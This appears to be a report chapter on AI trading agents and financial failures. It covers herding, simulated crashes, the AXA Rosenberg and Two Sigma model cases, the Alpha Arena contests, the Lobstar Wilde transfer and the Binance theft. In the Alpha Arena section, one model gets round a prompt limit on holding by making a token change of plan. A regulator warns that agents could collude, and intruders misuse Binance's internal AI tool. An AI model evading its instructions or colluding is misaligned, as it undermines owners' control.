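Economists usually define herding as traders copying each other, as opposed to independently reaching the same conclusion. The evidence on whether language models herd is mixed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of language-model trading agents, describes Federal Reserve experiments in which the models herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information. It also describes a study in which models copied analysts' ratings when the prompt included them.

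Agents can act alike even when they don't respond to each other. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models in experimental markets priced an asset close to its true value and formed smaller bubbles than people do. But their strategies also varied less than people's, which is an advantage as long as the shared strategy is right.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured this similarity directly. They gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response that the gap between the stock's price and its true value could explain. They then compared what was left. If N traders each have leftover behaviour with variance σ², and the average correlation between two traders is ρ, the variance of the group's average is

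(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as traders join and their individual quirks cancel out, but the second stays the same. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, about half as large. With 100 traders, the variance would fall to about 0.0002 if they were independent, but the measured correlation keeps it at about 0.010, nearly fifty times as high.

More capable models were also more alike, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. If this holds generally, buying models from several suppliers would protect a market less than it seems to. But the 21 pairs in the analysis come from only seven models, so they are not independent. Weak models may also give erratic answers, which would lower their correlation with other models, so part of the trend could come from this noise rather than from real similarity among the strong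 models.

*Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found more variety between companies' models in a trial at live market prices. Each of the 200 agents received $100,000 in simulated money for seven trading days in October 2026. The agents used four model families and worked in groups of ten, some isolated and some able to read each other's posts or notes. All ten isolated agents running Anthropic's Opus 5.5 bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, and five of them bought at the same price in the same second. Only five of the ten isolated DeepSeek agents and two of the ten isolated Grok agents bought the stock. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol kept an average of 82% of their money in an S&P 500 index fund.

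This doesn't necessarily contradict Ross and colleagues. They asked models to trade one invented stock using identical numbers, while these agents chose from the whole US market. Models with different portfolios could still respond in the same way to a sudden fall.

Communication increased the overlap in holdings in two of the four model families. Excluding the index fund, isolated DeepSeek agents had on average 14% of their money in the same stocks as one another, compared with 30% to 40% in the groups that communicated. In the DeepSeek group that shared notes, every member held semiconductor stocks, and together they lost $17,418 on them out of $1 million. But each combination of model and communication method had only one group, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The trades were also simulated, so they couldn't move prices, which is how similar portfolios can cause a crash.

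### From similar trades to a crash

Wang and Saxena simulated that step. They first asked three language models what they would do with 300 shares at various prices, with and without a recent loss. They then ran a market in which hundreds of agents followed those answers, each deciding once every four minutes. In one test without an attacker, a large sale alone pushed the price down 9.2%, about as far as in 2010, before it recovered.

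| 400 agents in the simulated market | Average deepest fall |
|---|---|
| No agents, or agents following GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek, with exchange price bands | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek, each agent on its own schedule | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek, deciding every minute | 35.9% |
| A mix of the three models | 12.8% |

DeepSeek often sold everything when the price had dropped and its position was losing money. Each sale lowered the price further and pushed more agents into a loss, so they sold too. Unlike an insulin pump's closed loop, which runs through one patient, this loop connected all the agents, because each one's trades changed the price that the others read. GPT-5.6 Luna did not trade on price movements alone, so it added nothing to the fall. The harm depended on how the agents responded to a falling market, since 400 identical agents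 would do no harm if they held their shares.

Faster decisions made the crash worse because agents sold again before buyers could absorb the earlier sales. The price bands helped only partly because they were based on a five-minute average price. When the agents' sales were spread over several minutes, that average fell and the bands moved down with it.

The choice of hard limit mattered even more. Individual investors commonly protect themselves with a stop-loss, which automatically sells a position once it has lost a set amount. When every agent had a stop-loss set at 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each round of forced sales triggered the next. A limit that instead stopped an agent from trading after a 3% loss kept the 2010-sized crash at 9.2%.

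The percentages depend on the simulated market. The 400 agents, with 300 shares each at $100, hold $12 million of stock, and selling that much over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6%. The simulated stock resembles a thinly traded one, and it would take many more agents to move a large company's share price as far. Robinhood, an American broker, had reported more than 150,000 accounts for AI agents by September 2026, but their owners don't all hold the same stock or use the same model. The simulation is good evidence that the mechanism can work, but much weaker evidence of how likely it is in a real market.

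### What central banks conclude

In its 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus*, the Bank of England warned that AI trading could lead firms to hold similar positions and act alike under stress. A parliamentary committee accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. In April 2026 the Bank rejected that criticism and said it was testing AI agents for herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The work includes the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), in which central banks watch language models manage portfolios in a simulated market.

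Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) raises the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models. Also in June, Democrats on a US House committee sent the SEC 13 questions about correlated trading by AI agents. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

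The committee itself was more measured that month. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), it judged that the use of AI agents in the most important financial functions was still limited, but warned that they could amplify market stress even if each one did what its owner intended. In an October survey of UK financial firms, 46% of those that answered in full had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover firms in many lines of business, so they don't measure the share of trading that agents carry out.

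Nobody has established how similarly AI traders behave in real markets. A standard economic measure of herding compares investors' purchases and sales of each stock, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that had applied it to live trading by agents. Ross and colleagues want regulators to test each model and also check for correlation across models. To check for correlation in live accounts, a regulator would need to know which model placed each order.

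## Portfolio management: coding errors, tampering and live trials of AI managers

Knight Capital's faulty router lost more than $10 million a minute, and senior staff soon noticed the problem. But an error in portfolio management software can go unnoticed for years. The software may buy sensible shares in the wrong amounts and leave the client with a disappointing return, which many clients also get when their managers have made no mistake.

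The two clearest cases come from quantitative managers, firms that choose investments with computer models. AXA Rosenberg's model contained a coding error, a reliability failure. A Two Sigma employee allegedly tampered with the firm's models, which would be an insider security failure. Both cases involve older automation rather than language models. Since late 2025, researchers have also let language models manage money without anyone approving the trades, and most of those models have lost money.

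### From forecasts to holdings

A quantitative manager's software typically has three parts. A forecasting model estimates how much each share will return. A risk model estimates how much those returns could vary, and how far shares will rise and fall together because of something they have in common, such as industry or country. An optimiser then weighs the forecasts against the risks to compute how much of each share to hold.

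Take the simplest case, two shares that move independently of each other. The mix with the highest expected return for its risk holds each share in proportion to

forecast return / variance

Here the forecast is the return above what cash would earn. Variance is the square of volatility, which measures how far a year's return typically differs from its average.

Suppose the forecasts are 6% for an oil company and 3% for a grocer. Each share has 10% volatility from events at the company itself, and the oil company has another 20% from the oil price, a risk shared with other energy companies. Variances add, so the oil company's is 0.10² + 0.20² = 0.05 and the grocer's is 0.10² = 0.01. The formula gives 0.06 / 0.05 = 1.2 for the oil company and 0.03 / 0.01 = 3 for the grocer, so the portfolio should be 29% in the oil company and 71% in the grocer.

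Now suppose the risk model sends the oil-price risk as a decimal, 0.20, to an optimiser that takes percentages. The optimiser treats it as 0.20%, a hundredth of the true figure, so the oil-price risk almost disappears from the calculation. The oil company's result rises from 1.2 to about 6.

| | Correct risk number | Wrongly scaled risk number |
|---|---|---|
| Oil company's weight | 29% | 67% |
| Grocer's weight | 71% | 33% |
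| Expected return above cash | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| Volatility the software reports | 9.6% | 7.5% |
| True volatility | 9.6% | 15.3% |

The second portfolio looks reasonable. It holds the same two shares, and the software calculates a lower volatility for it than for the correct one, but its true volatility is about twice that figure. Its expected return is also higher, because the error shifts money into the riskier share. If the oil price holds up for a few years, the client will be pleased with the result.

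### AXA Rosenberg's scaling error

AXA Rosenberg made almost the same mistake. Its co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, had created the firm's model, which had the same three parts as the example. According to the SEC's 2011 order against the firm, programmers connected a new risk model to the optimiser in 2007. The risk model sent some figures as decimals and others as percentages, and the code did not convert them to one scale. The optimiser therefore gave too little weight to common risks, such as a portfolio's exposure to one industry. PLANSPONSOR's *SEC Charges AXA Rosenberg Units with Securities Fraud* reports that the error disabled a key component for managing risk.

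The optimiser recommended portfolios, which a manager could in principle have rejected, but a manager reading a list of several hundred holdings has little chance of noticing that one input was a hundred times too small.

The error entered the model in April 2007, according to CBS News. An employee noticed odd results in June 2009 while comparing the risk model with a newer version. According to PLANSPONSOR's report on the SEC's later order against Rosenberg, he learned of the error that month, told others to keep quiet about it and not to fix it immediately, and in October denied to the board that the model had any significant errors. The chief executive found out in November. By then the firm had taken five months to correct the error, which had been in the model for about two and a half years.

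The firm told SEC examiners about the error in late March 2010, after learning that an examination was coming, and told clients on 15 April. Before that, it had blamed weak results on market volatility, which was plausible because the error had persisted through the 2008 financial crisis.

The SEC put the losses at about $217 million across more than 600 client portfolios. AXA Rosenberg agreed to repay all of it and to pay a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry, according to the SEC. The agency's charges dealt mainly with the concealment. In *AXA Rosenberg*, its account of how it credited one executive for cooperating, the SEC calls these the first enforcement actions to arise from errors in a quantitative investment model.

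Investors also sued, and the firm settled for another $65 million. Insurance Journal's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (2011) reports that the firm's assets fell from about $70 billion at the end of 2009 to $29 billion in June 2011, partly because clients left over the error. The lost business was probably the largest cost to the firm. Some of those clients may have left because the firm hid the error for ten months, and might have stayed if it had disclosed the bug promptly.

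### Tampering at Two Sigma

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, combines the forecasts of many models, so it wants each new model to add information that the others lack. If three models have equal weight and the third secretly copies the first, the first model's forecast gets two-thirds of the weight, and the firm has only two independent forecasts instead of the three it thinks it has.

The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Jian Wu, who built models for Two Sigma, deliberately altered at least 14 live models between November 2021 and August 2023 so that they effectively copied the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, while telling the firm that they were unique. The firm then bought and sold securities for its clients in amounts and concentrations it had not intended.

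According to the SEC's January 2025 order against Two Sigma, Wu could do this because the firm reviewed models before they went live but kept some of their parameters, the adjustable numbers that shape a forecast, in a database that modellers could edit afterwards without approval. Employees had identified the weakness by March 2019, but the firm did not deal with it until August 2023.

According to the order, the changes raised the returns of some funds and accounts by more than $400 million in total and lowered those of others by about $165 million. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million and agreed to a $90 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings. By those figures, the tampering raised clients' combined profits by at least $235 million, so an alarm based only on the firm's total performance would not have flagged a loss.

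The order also faulted Two Sigma for making some departing employees declare that they had not complained to any government agency. Such a requirement matters more at a quantitative firm than at most others because outsiders have almost no way to find faults in a secret model.

In September 2025 federal prosecutors charged Wu with laundering money and with two kinds of fraud, wire and securities. Wu could face up to 20 years in prison on each charge. *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that Wu's inflated year-end pay was about $23 million, that Wu tested the models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, and that Wu made further changes to hide the earlier ones after the firm found the scheme. Two Sigma fired Wu in 2024. Prosecutors described Wu as a fugitive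 when they announced the charges. Wu appears not to have been arrested or tried since, so no court has tested the allegations.

The remedy, which is ordinary practice at software companies, is to have a second person approve every change to a live model, including changes to its parameters, and to keep a record that the modeller can't edit. Knight had no second person checking the work when its technician missed a server.

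### Telling an error from bad luck

Suppose a fault costs a portfolio 2% a year, and the portfolio's returns vary by 10% a year (the standard deviation). The manager watches the monthly returns and wants to know when they prove that something is wrong. The number of months needed is

n = 12 × ((1.645 + 0.842) × 10 / 2)² ≈ 1,855

That is about 155 years. The 1.645 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of catching a real shortfall. A manager who accepts a 50% chance of catching it can drop the 0.842 and needs about 812 months, or 68 years.

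The calculation assumes that monthly returns are independent, follow a bell curve and have constant volatility. It also assumes that the manager knows what the average return would have been without the fault. In practice, nobody knows that average, so the true wait would be longer.

AXA Rosenberg's error ran for about 31 months. Over that period, this test would have had roughly a 9% chance of detecting a 2% shortfall, barely above its 5% chance of a false alarm when there was no fault. The actual shortfall may have been much smaller. If the $217 million had fallen evenly on $70 billion of assets, it would have come to about 0.12% a year. The losses were uneven, so some portfolios did worse, but it was reasonable for clients to accept volatility as the explanation.

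If the manager subtracts the return of a closely matched index, and the difference varies by only 4% a year, the wait falls to about 25 years. A firm that runs hundreds of portfolios could pool their results, but market shocks and any flaw in a shared model affect them all at once, so 600 portfolios provide much less information than 600 independent tests. If the firm instead tested each portfolio separately at a 5% false-alarm rate, about 30 of 600 healthy portfolios would look broken.

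Volatility is much easier to measure than average return. In the oil and grocery example, the software reported volatility of 7.5% when the true figure was 15.3%. Under the same assumptions, a test that compares the reported volatility with the actual monthly swings would have about an 81% chance of catching the error within six months, and 96% within a year. But AXA Rosenberg's error coincided with a crisis in which volatility was far above what most risk models had forecast, so a risk manager who saw the mismatch in late 2008 would have had good reason to blame the crisis.

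The best tests check the optimiser's output directly instead of relying on returns. A programmer can give the optimiser a two-share problem with a known answer, as in the table above, and see that it puts 67% in oil instead of 29%. Or a second team can write its own optimiser and run both on the same inputs every day. This comparison would have found AXA Rosenberg's error in 2007, provided the second team had not copied the first team's conversion code. It would not have caught the changes at Two Sigma if both programs had read the same altered parameters.

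### Alpha Arena

A language model acting as portfolio manager may read data and reply with a trade, leaving no separate forecast, risk estimate or optimiser to test. The best-known live trial is Alpha Arena, run by Nof1, an American AI research company. In its first season, six models each traded cryptocurrencies with $10,000 of real money for 17 days from 18 October 2025, without human intervention.

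Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the set-up. Every two to three minutes, software sent each model the latest prices, some standard indicators and the state of its account, but no news. The model could buy, bet on a fall, hold or close a position. It also chose the size of the trade, a profit target and its own stop-loss, so the stop-loss was not a hard limit.

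The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and let a trader bet far more than the account contains. With about $10,300 in its account, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 took a position in bitcoin worth about $67,000. It reviewed the position 443 times over nearly 16 hours and kept it until bitcoin had risen 2.75% and the trade closed automatically at its target. The gain was about $1,840, or 18% of the account. A fall to the stop-loss, 1.5% below the purchase price, would have cost about 10% of the account.

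Only two of the six models finished with a profit. Published accounts of the final results differ (see table). The first column comes from Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese review of the contest. The second is derived from balances that Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, posted and that ForkLog reported in *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

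| Model | Return (Sina) | Return (ForkLog) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22% | +22% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +5% | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% | −42% |
| Grok 4 | −45% | −58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% | −46% |
| GPT-5 | −63% | −59% |

The figures for Grok and Gemini appear to be swapped in one of the lists. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports the same gain for the winner as Sina does, and the same loss of more than 62% for GPT-5. On either list, the six accounts together lost between 28% and 30% of their $60,000.

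Fees were large for such small accounts. Qwen paid $1,654 and Gemini $1,331, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. If the final balances already include those fees, Qwen made about $3,900 from trading and paid more than 40% of that in fees. Gemini made 238 trades, compared with 43 for Qwen and 38 for Claude, and Sina partly blames Gemini's result on how often it traded. But by Sina's figures, fees account for less than a quarter of Gemini's loss, so most of it came from losing trades.

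Fees were a bigger problem in Nof1's test runs before the contest, when the models kept taking tiny gains that the fees wiped out. Nof1 then rewrote the prompt to require exit plans and encourage fewer, larger trades. The contest results therefore reflect both the models and a prompt that people had already tuned. Nof1 also found that seemingly trivial changes to the prompt's wording could alter how a model traded.

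In those test runs, an early prompt listed prices from newest to oldest and said so, yet several models read them in the opposite order and got the state of the market backwards. The error resembles AXA Rosenberg's bug, because the numbers were correct but the software misread the convention. In another run, a smaller Qwen model made an arithmetic mistake in its own profit target, detected that the figures didn't match, and then held the position instead of taking the profit. A rule written into a prompt can be a weak limit even when nobody is attacking the agent. In a version that allowed no more than three "hold" decisions in a row, Gemini 2.5 Flash issued a token change of plan and went back to holding.

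### Later trials

Nof1 ran a larger contest, Season 1.5, from 20 November 2025 to early December. Eight models traded tokens that followed the prices of American technology shares and the Nasdaq index. Each model had four accounts of $10,000, for a total of $320,000 across all models. One account had baseline rules, another required strict stop-losses, a third showed the model its rivals' results, and the last had a looser limit on borrowing.

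According to Sina, only six of the 32 accounts made money, and the 32 together lost about a third of the stake, roughly $107,000. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 12.1% across its four accounts. It gained 34.6% in the account where it could see its rivals, but the other three averaged less than 5%. Reporting only the best account would have made its return look nearly three times as high.

Qwen's low trading rate in October did not carry over to a different market and prompt. It won the first season with 43 trades but made 1,418 in one of its accounts this time, while Grok made 158 under the same rules.

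In April 2026, the University of Hong Kong's business school began a six-week trial in which ten AI models traded currencies, precious metals and a share index, each starting with $100,000. The school's release, *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), reports returns from +9.9% for Alibaba's Qwen to −15.1% for DeepSeek, although one passage credits Kimi with the strongest return, which contradicts the main ranking. GPT-5.4 took little risk and roughly broke even. The school calls this live trading, but it is unclear whether the accounts held real money, and the release gives no figures for fees.

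In Hong Kong, too, the models that traded most did not have the best returns. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each made more than 1,000 trades, and DeepSeek and Claude lost money. Qwen, Kimi and ByteDance's Seed had the best returns and made between 500 and 800 trades. Grok made only about 200 and was not among the leaders.

Nof1 raised $15 million in May 2026 and plans a second season with its own model, web search and longer trading periods, but the season had not started by late November. After the first two contests, Azhang thought that handing money over entirely to language models does not work yet. The models he tested are now more than a year old, so the results are a poor guide to how current ones would trade.

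### What a few weeks of trading can show

Halfway through the first Alpha Arena season, Qwen and DeepSeek had more than doubled their money, but this was weak evidence that they could trade well. *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) simulated a trader who bought and sold the same coins at random, with similar borrowing and a similar number of trades. The random trader did as well as the best model about 10% of the time. With six independent random traders, the chance that at least one would do that well is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. A week later, most of the gains had gone, and Ross found that none of the final results were better than random trading.

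The detection formula gives a rough idea of how long a convincing trial would take. The six final returns on Sina's list have a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points. If all of that spread was luck and one model had a true edge of 5% per season, enough to nearly triple its money in a year, a trial would need about 300 seasons of 17 days, or 14 years, to have an 80% chance of detecting the edge. Less borrowing would reduce the swings but shrink the edge in proportion, so the trial would need to be about as long.

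ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the blog Flat Circle tracked 11 such contests. At least one model made money in each, which is unremarkable when several compete, but the median model was profitable in only two. If the median model were equally likely to make or lose money in each contest, it would be profitable in two or fewer out of 11 about 3% of the time. The contests probably overlapped in time and in the models they tested, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. It still suggests that the typical model loses money, as a trader with no edge would be expected to after paying fees. ThinkAdvisor notes that most professional fund managers also trail the market. The first Alpha Arena season had no simple comparison, such as buying and holding bitcoin.

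A short trial measures a model's behaviour much better than its ability to make money. In 17 days each model made about 10,000 decisions, so an observer can learn a good deal about how often it trades, how much it borrows and whether it follows its own exit plan. Fees are known to the dollar. A firm could reasonably reject a model after a week for overtrading or getting round its instructions, but a week's profits would not be a good reason to use one.

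It would also have to repeat the test after every change to the prompt, because small changes in wording can alter how often a model trades and how much it bets. An employee with access to the prompt could therefore shift a portfolio much as Wu allegedly did by changing parameters, and clients would have just as much trouble detecting the change from their returns.

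## Crypto transfers that cannot be reversed: Lobstar Wilde and Binance

A firm that finds an error in a portfolio can sell the wrong shares and repay its clients, even years later. Mistakes with cryptocurrency often become obvious within minutes, but by then the money is gone. In February 2026 an autonomous AI agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger about 52.4 million tokens, apparently a thousand times too many, which was a reliability failure. In October, thieves took $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange by trading volume. The theft was a security failure, and people carried it out with some help from one of Binance's own AI tools.

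### Wallets, keys and final transfers

Cryptocurrency consists of entries in a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers each keep a copy of. A wallet is software or a device that holds a signing key, a long secret number. To send coins, the wallet uses the key to sign a message that gives the amount and the recipient's address. Computers on the network check that the signature is valid and the balance is large enough, then add the transfer to the ledger. They can't check who used the key or why, so they process a thief's transfer the same way as the owner's. After the network confirms a transfer, nobody can delete it. The coins come back only if whoever controls the new address signs a transfer returning them.

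In *"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars*, Chloe (2026) contrasts this with card refunds and bank reversals. The difference is one of degree, since Hsu and colleagues also class bank wire transfers as irreversible, and the companies that issue some crypto tokens can freeze them. But a bank knows its customers and can ask another bank for help, while the owner of a blockchain address may be unknown.

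### How Lobstar Wilde emptied its wallet

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built Lobstar Wilde with OpenClaw, the software behind the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails. He gave it an account on X, access to trading services, and a wallet containing $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, its task was to turn the money into $1 million. Strangers then created a token in its honour, LOBSTAR, gave the agent 5% of the supply, and arranged for it to receive fees whenever people traded the token.

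The agent often bought a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and sent it to people who begged for money, usually with an insult. On 22 February a user called treasure David asked for 4 SOL, worth about $320, to treat an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent sent everything it had, 52,439,283 LOBSTAR.

Pash, writing as pashpashpash, explains the error in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. OpenClaw stores an agent's long-term notes in files separate from the current conversation. When a conversation gets too long, the software prompts the agent to save important facts to those files, then condenses the older messages. This time the conversation crashed first, because one message contained a tool name longer than the model provider's 200-character limit. The provider then rejected every further request, including the request to condense the conversation. Pash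 had to start a new session, and none of the files recorded that the wallet already held a large gift of LOBSTAR.

He told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. The agent resumed its habit of giving tokens to beggars but did not learn what its wallet already held. When treasure David asked for money, the agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR, checked the balance, found 52 million tokens and mistook them all for the new purchase.

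The agent didn't need to remember its balance, because the blockchain recorded it accurately the whole time. It needed one subtraction:

tokens bought = balance after purchase − balance before purchase

If the purchase had brought in 52,000 tokens, for example, the balance would have risen from 52,387,283 to 52,439,283, and the agent would have sent 52,000. Pash lists checking the balance before and after a transaction among the habits that protect people who build agents.

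### The thousandfold error

A user on X called Branch offered another explanation, which ForkLog reports. Branch suggested that the agent wanted to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, and misread the format of a number that the wallet software returned. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, gives 52,439 as the intended amount without attributing it to anyone. The arithmetic is

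52,439,283 / 52,439 ≈ 1,000

The dollar values fit this roughly. Published valuations of the whole transfer run from $250,000 to $450,000, so a thousandth of it was worth between $250 and $450, and the stranger had asked for about $320. (In its own post about the accident, the agent described the intended gift as four dollars, which would make the error much larger. It was probably a joke or a second mistake.)

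But a misplaced decimal point doesn't explain why the transfer exactly emptied the wallet. If the agent had calculated a gift of 52,439 tokens and multiplied it by a thousand, the result would have matched the full balance only by coincidence. Pash's account, in which the agent sent whatever balance it saw, explains the match. It doesn't explain how an agent could spend $300, see tokens worth hundreds of thousands of dollars and fail to detect the discrepancy.

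Both explanations may be right. If the agent mistook the old balance for its purchase and also read 52,439,283 as 52,439.283, the amount would have looked about right for a $300 purchase. *The $450,000 Lesson No One Asked For* (Noelle, 2026) describes such a combination, in which the memory loss came first and led to the decimal error. The question can't be settled without the agent's logs, but Pash's explanation accounts for more of the known facts than the decimal error alone.

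The stranger's message was probably a lie, but that doesn't make the case a security failure. Pash rules out prompt injection, and the agent had been giving money to beggars whether or not their stories were true. The lie may have got treasure David a gift of $320. The agent sent the rest of the money by mistake, and an honest request would have triggered the same mistake just as easily.

### Paper value and sale value

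Treasure David sold the tokens within about fifteen minutes for roughly $40,000. That is 16% of the transfer's value according to the agent and Sikder ($250,000), and 9% of its value according to SolanaFloor ($441,000). ForkLog's account suggests that the valuations differ because the price rose after the transfer, from $250,000 when the agent sent the tokens to about $440,000 later.

The sale raised so little because there weren't enough buyers. Small tokens often trade against a pool that contains some of the token and some of another currency. If the pool holds X tokens and Y dollars, the quoted price is Y/X, but in a common design, someone who sells q tokens receives

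Y × q / (X + q)

If the pool held 10 million LOBSTAR and $47,600, the price would have been about 0.48 cents per token. The whole transfer would be worth $250,000 at that price, but selling it into the pool would have brought in only about $40,000. These pool sizes are inferred from the reported sale, ignoring fees. Pash could not have sold the tokens all at once for anything near $441,000 either, so $40,000 is a better estimate of what the mistake cost him than the figure in his title.

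Pash may have lost nothing overall. The story spread, the price recovered, and within 24 hours people had traded about $42 million of LOBSTAR. The trading fees went to the agent's wallet, which he says held more than $300,000 by the end of the day. SolanaFloor estimated that the tokens the stranger had sold were worth almost $550,000.

Some traders therefore suspected a publicity stunt, which is reasonable because the incident made money for the wallet and the apparent sacrifice of $441,000 was really a gift worth about $40,000. A mistake is still more likely, because Pash has published a specific technical explanation that makes his own set-up look careless, and nobody could count on the price recovering after a sale that large. Noelle, whose company sells controls for AI agents, argues that it doesn't matter whether the transfer was staged because the danger is real either way. The danger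 was real for this wallet, which had no limit that could have stopped the transfer, but a staged transfer shouldn't be included in counts of how often agents make such errors.

### How thieves reached Binance's wallets

Binance published its first reconstruction of the October theft on 3 November. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes five months of preparation. In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered copy of a developer tool. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the intruders had already learned who worked on the wallets. In September, someone posing as a project director approached a second engineer about a job at a company that did not exist. After several interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

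On 20 October the intruders used this engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to reach the systems of two more engineers who worked on wallets. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to access the service that signs Binance's transfers. The network then accepted their transfers as if Binance had made them.

According to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026), the first transfers began at 20:05 UTC on 29 October. Within four minutes the thieves had taken 233.46 million units of the currency XRP from five hot wallets, which an exchange keeps connected to the internet so that it can pay customers quickly. They then took bitcoin, ether and other currencies. Binance noticed the unusual movements and suspended withdrawals, but this did not stop the theft, because the intruders had given themselves permission to move money outside the normal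 withdrawal system. Staff had to develop a way to revoke that permission during the attack. The last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56.

Over those 231 minutes, the average loss was

$6.34 billion / 231 = about $27 million per minute

or more than two and a half times Knight Capital's rate. Knight's staff were fighting their own faulty program, whereas Binance's had opponents who had prepared for months and could respond to whatever the defenders did.

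The FBI blamed North Korea within days. It linked the theft to a hacking campaign it calls TraderTraitor, which US authorities had already blamed for other large crypto thefts (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). North Korea called the accusation absurd (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says it's in 'very strong' health after record $6.3B hack*), and no court has tested it.

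### Frozen, replaced and recovered

News reports about Binance give figures for frozen, replacement and recovered money, which are easy to confuse. Frozen money is out of the thieves' reach, but Binance doesn't necessarily have it back. Replacement money comes from Binance's own funds. Recovered money is stolen money that has been returned.

| | Amount | Share of the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen on 29 October | $6.34 billion | 100% |
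| Frozen or intercepted by 3 November | about $2.85 billion | 45% |
| Replaced by Binance by 3 November | about $6 billion | 95% |
| Recovered by 2 December | $28 million | 0.4% |

Most of the freezing happened within an hour of the alarm. In that time, Tether and Circle, which issue tokens designed to stay worth one dollar, froze more than $2.3 billion, according to *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026). They could do this because the issuer of a token can block an address from moving it. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer with that power. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the thieves converted most of what they had into ether through thousands of seemingly automated transactions. The FBI published a list of their addresses and asked exchanges and other crypto businesses to block transactions connected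 with those addresses. Such blocks make the money harder to spend only if the businesses cooperate.

*Binance hack* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that on 22 November about $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack, and that Binance would not confirm how much it had recovered. The $28 million in the table comes from *Binance hack recovery* (The Korea Daily, 2026), which calls it the first major recovery. When *Binance lifts crypto withdrawal freeze as '$6.3bn theft recovery complete'* (Cabral, 2026) reported in late November that the recovery was complete, this can therefore only have meant that Binance had restored its reserves and services.

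Binance covered its customers' losses with company money. Binance (2026) said on 31 October that it had set aside more than $6.34 billion from its emergency fund for users, part of an insurance fund for futures trading, and its own treasury. Some customers left anyway, and IBTimes UK's *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack* (2026) puts net withdrawals after the theft at $4.72 billion. *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Binance had reimbursed its users by December, but that the emergency fund was down to about $500 million, half its full size. Even a full fund would have covered less than a sixth of the theft. Binance could reimburse its customers because it had enough other money, and a smaller exchange with the same weakness might have failed.

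### How much the AI tool mattered

People chose the target, deceived the engineers and sent the money to their own addresses. They misused the AI tool for one step. The theft is therefore poor evidence about how an autonomous agent behaves when it controls a wallet.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was that the victim had AI. The rest of the attack used familiar methods, such as a fake recruiter, stolen credentials and an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," he said. Segal's company sells software that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so he has a commercial reason to draw attention to fake interviews. But the timeline supports his view. The intruders already controlled one engineer's computer and knew who worked on the wallets, and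 they had nine days between using the AI tool and stealing the money, so they might well have found another way to reach those colleagues.

However, the intruders did use the tool in the theft, and Binance rebuilt it afterwards. An internal assistant becomes more useful as it gains access to more systems, but an intruder who takes over an employee's computer may be able to use all of that access. It is unclear whether Binance's tool saved the intruders a few hours or gave them something they could not have got otherwise. If it only saved time, better security for the tool would have delayed the theft without preventing it.

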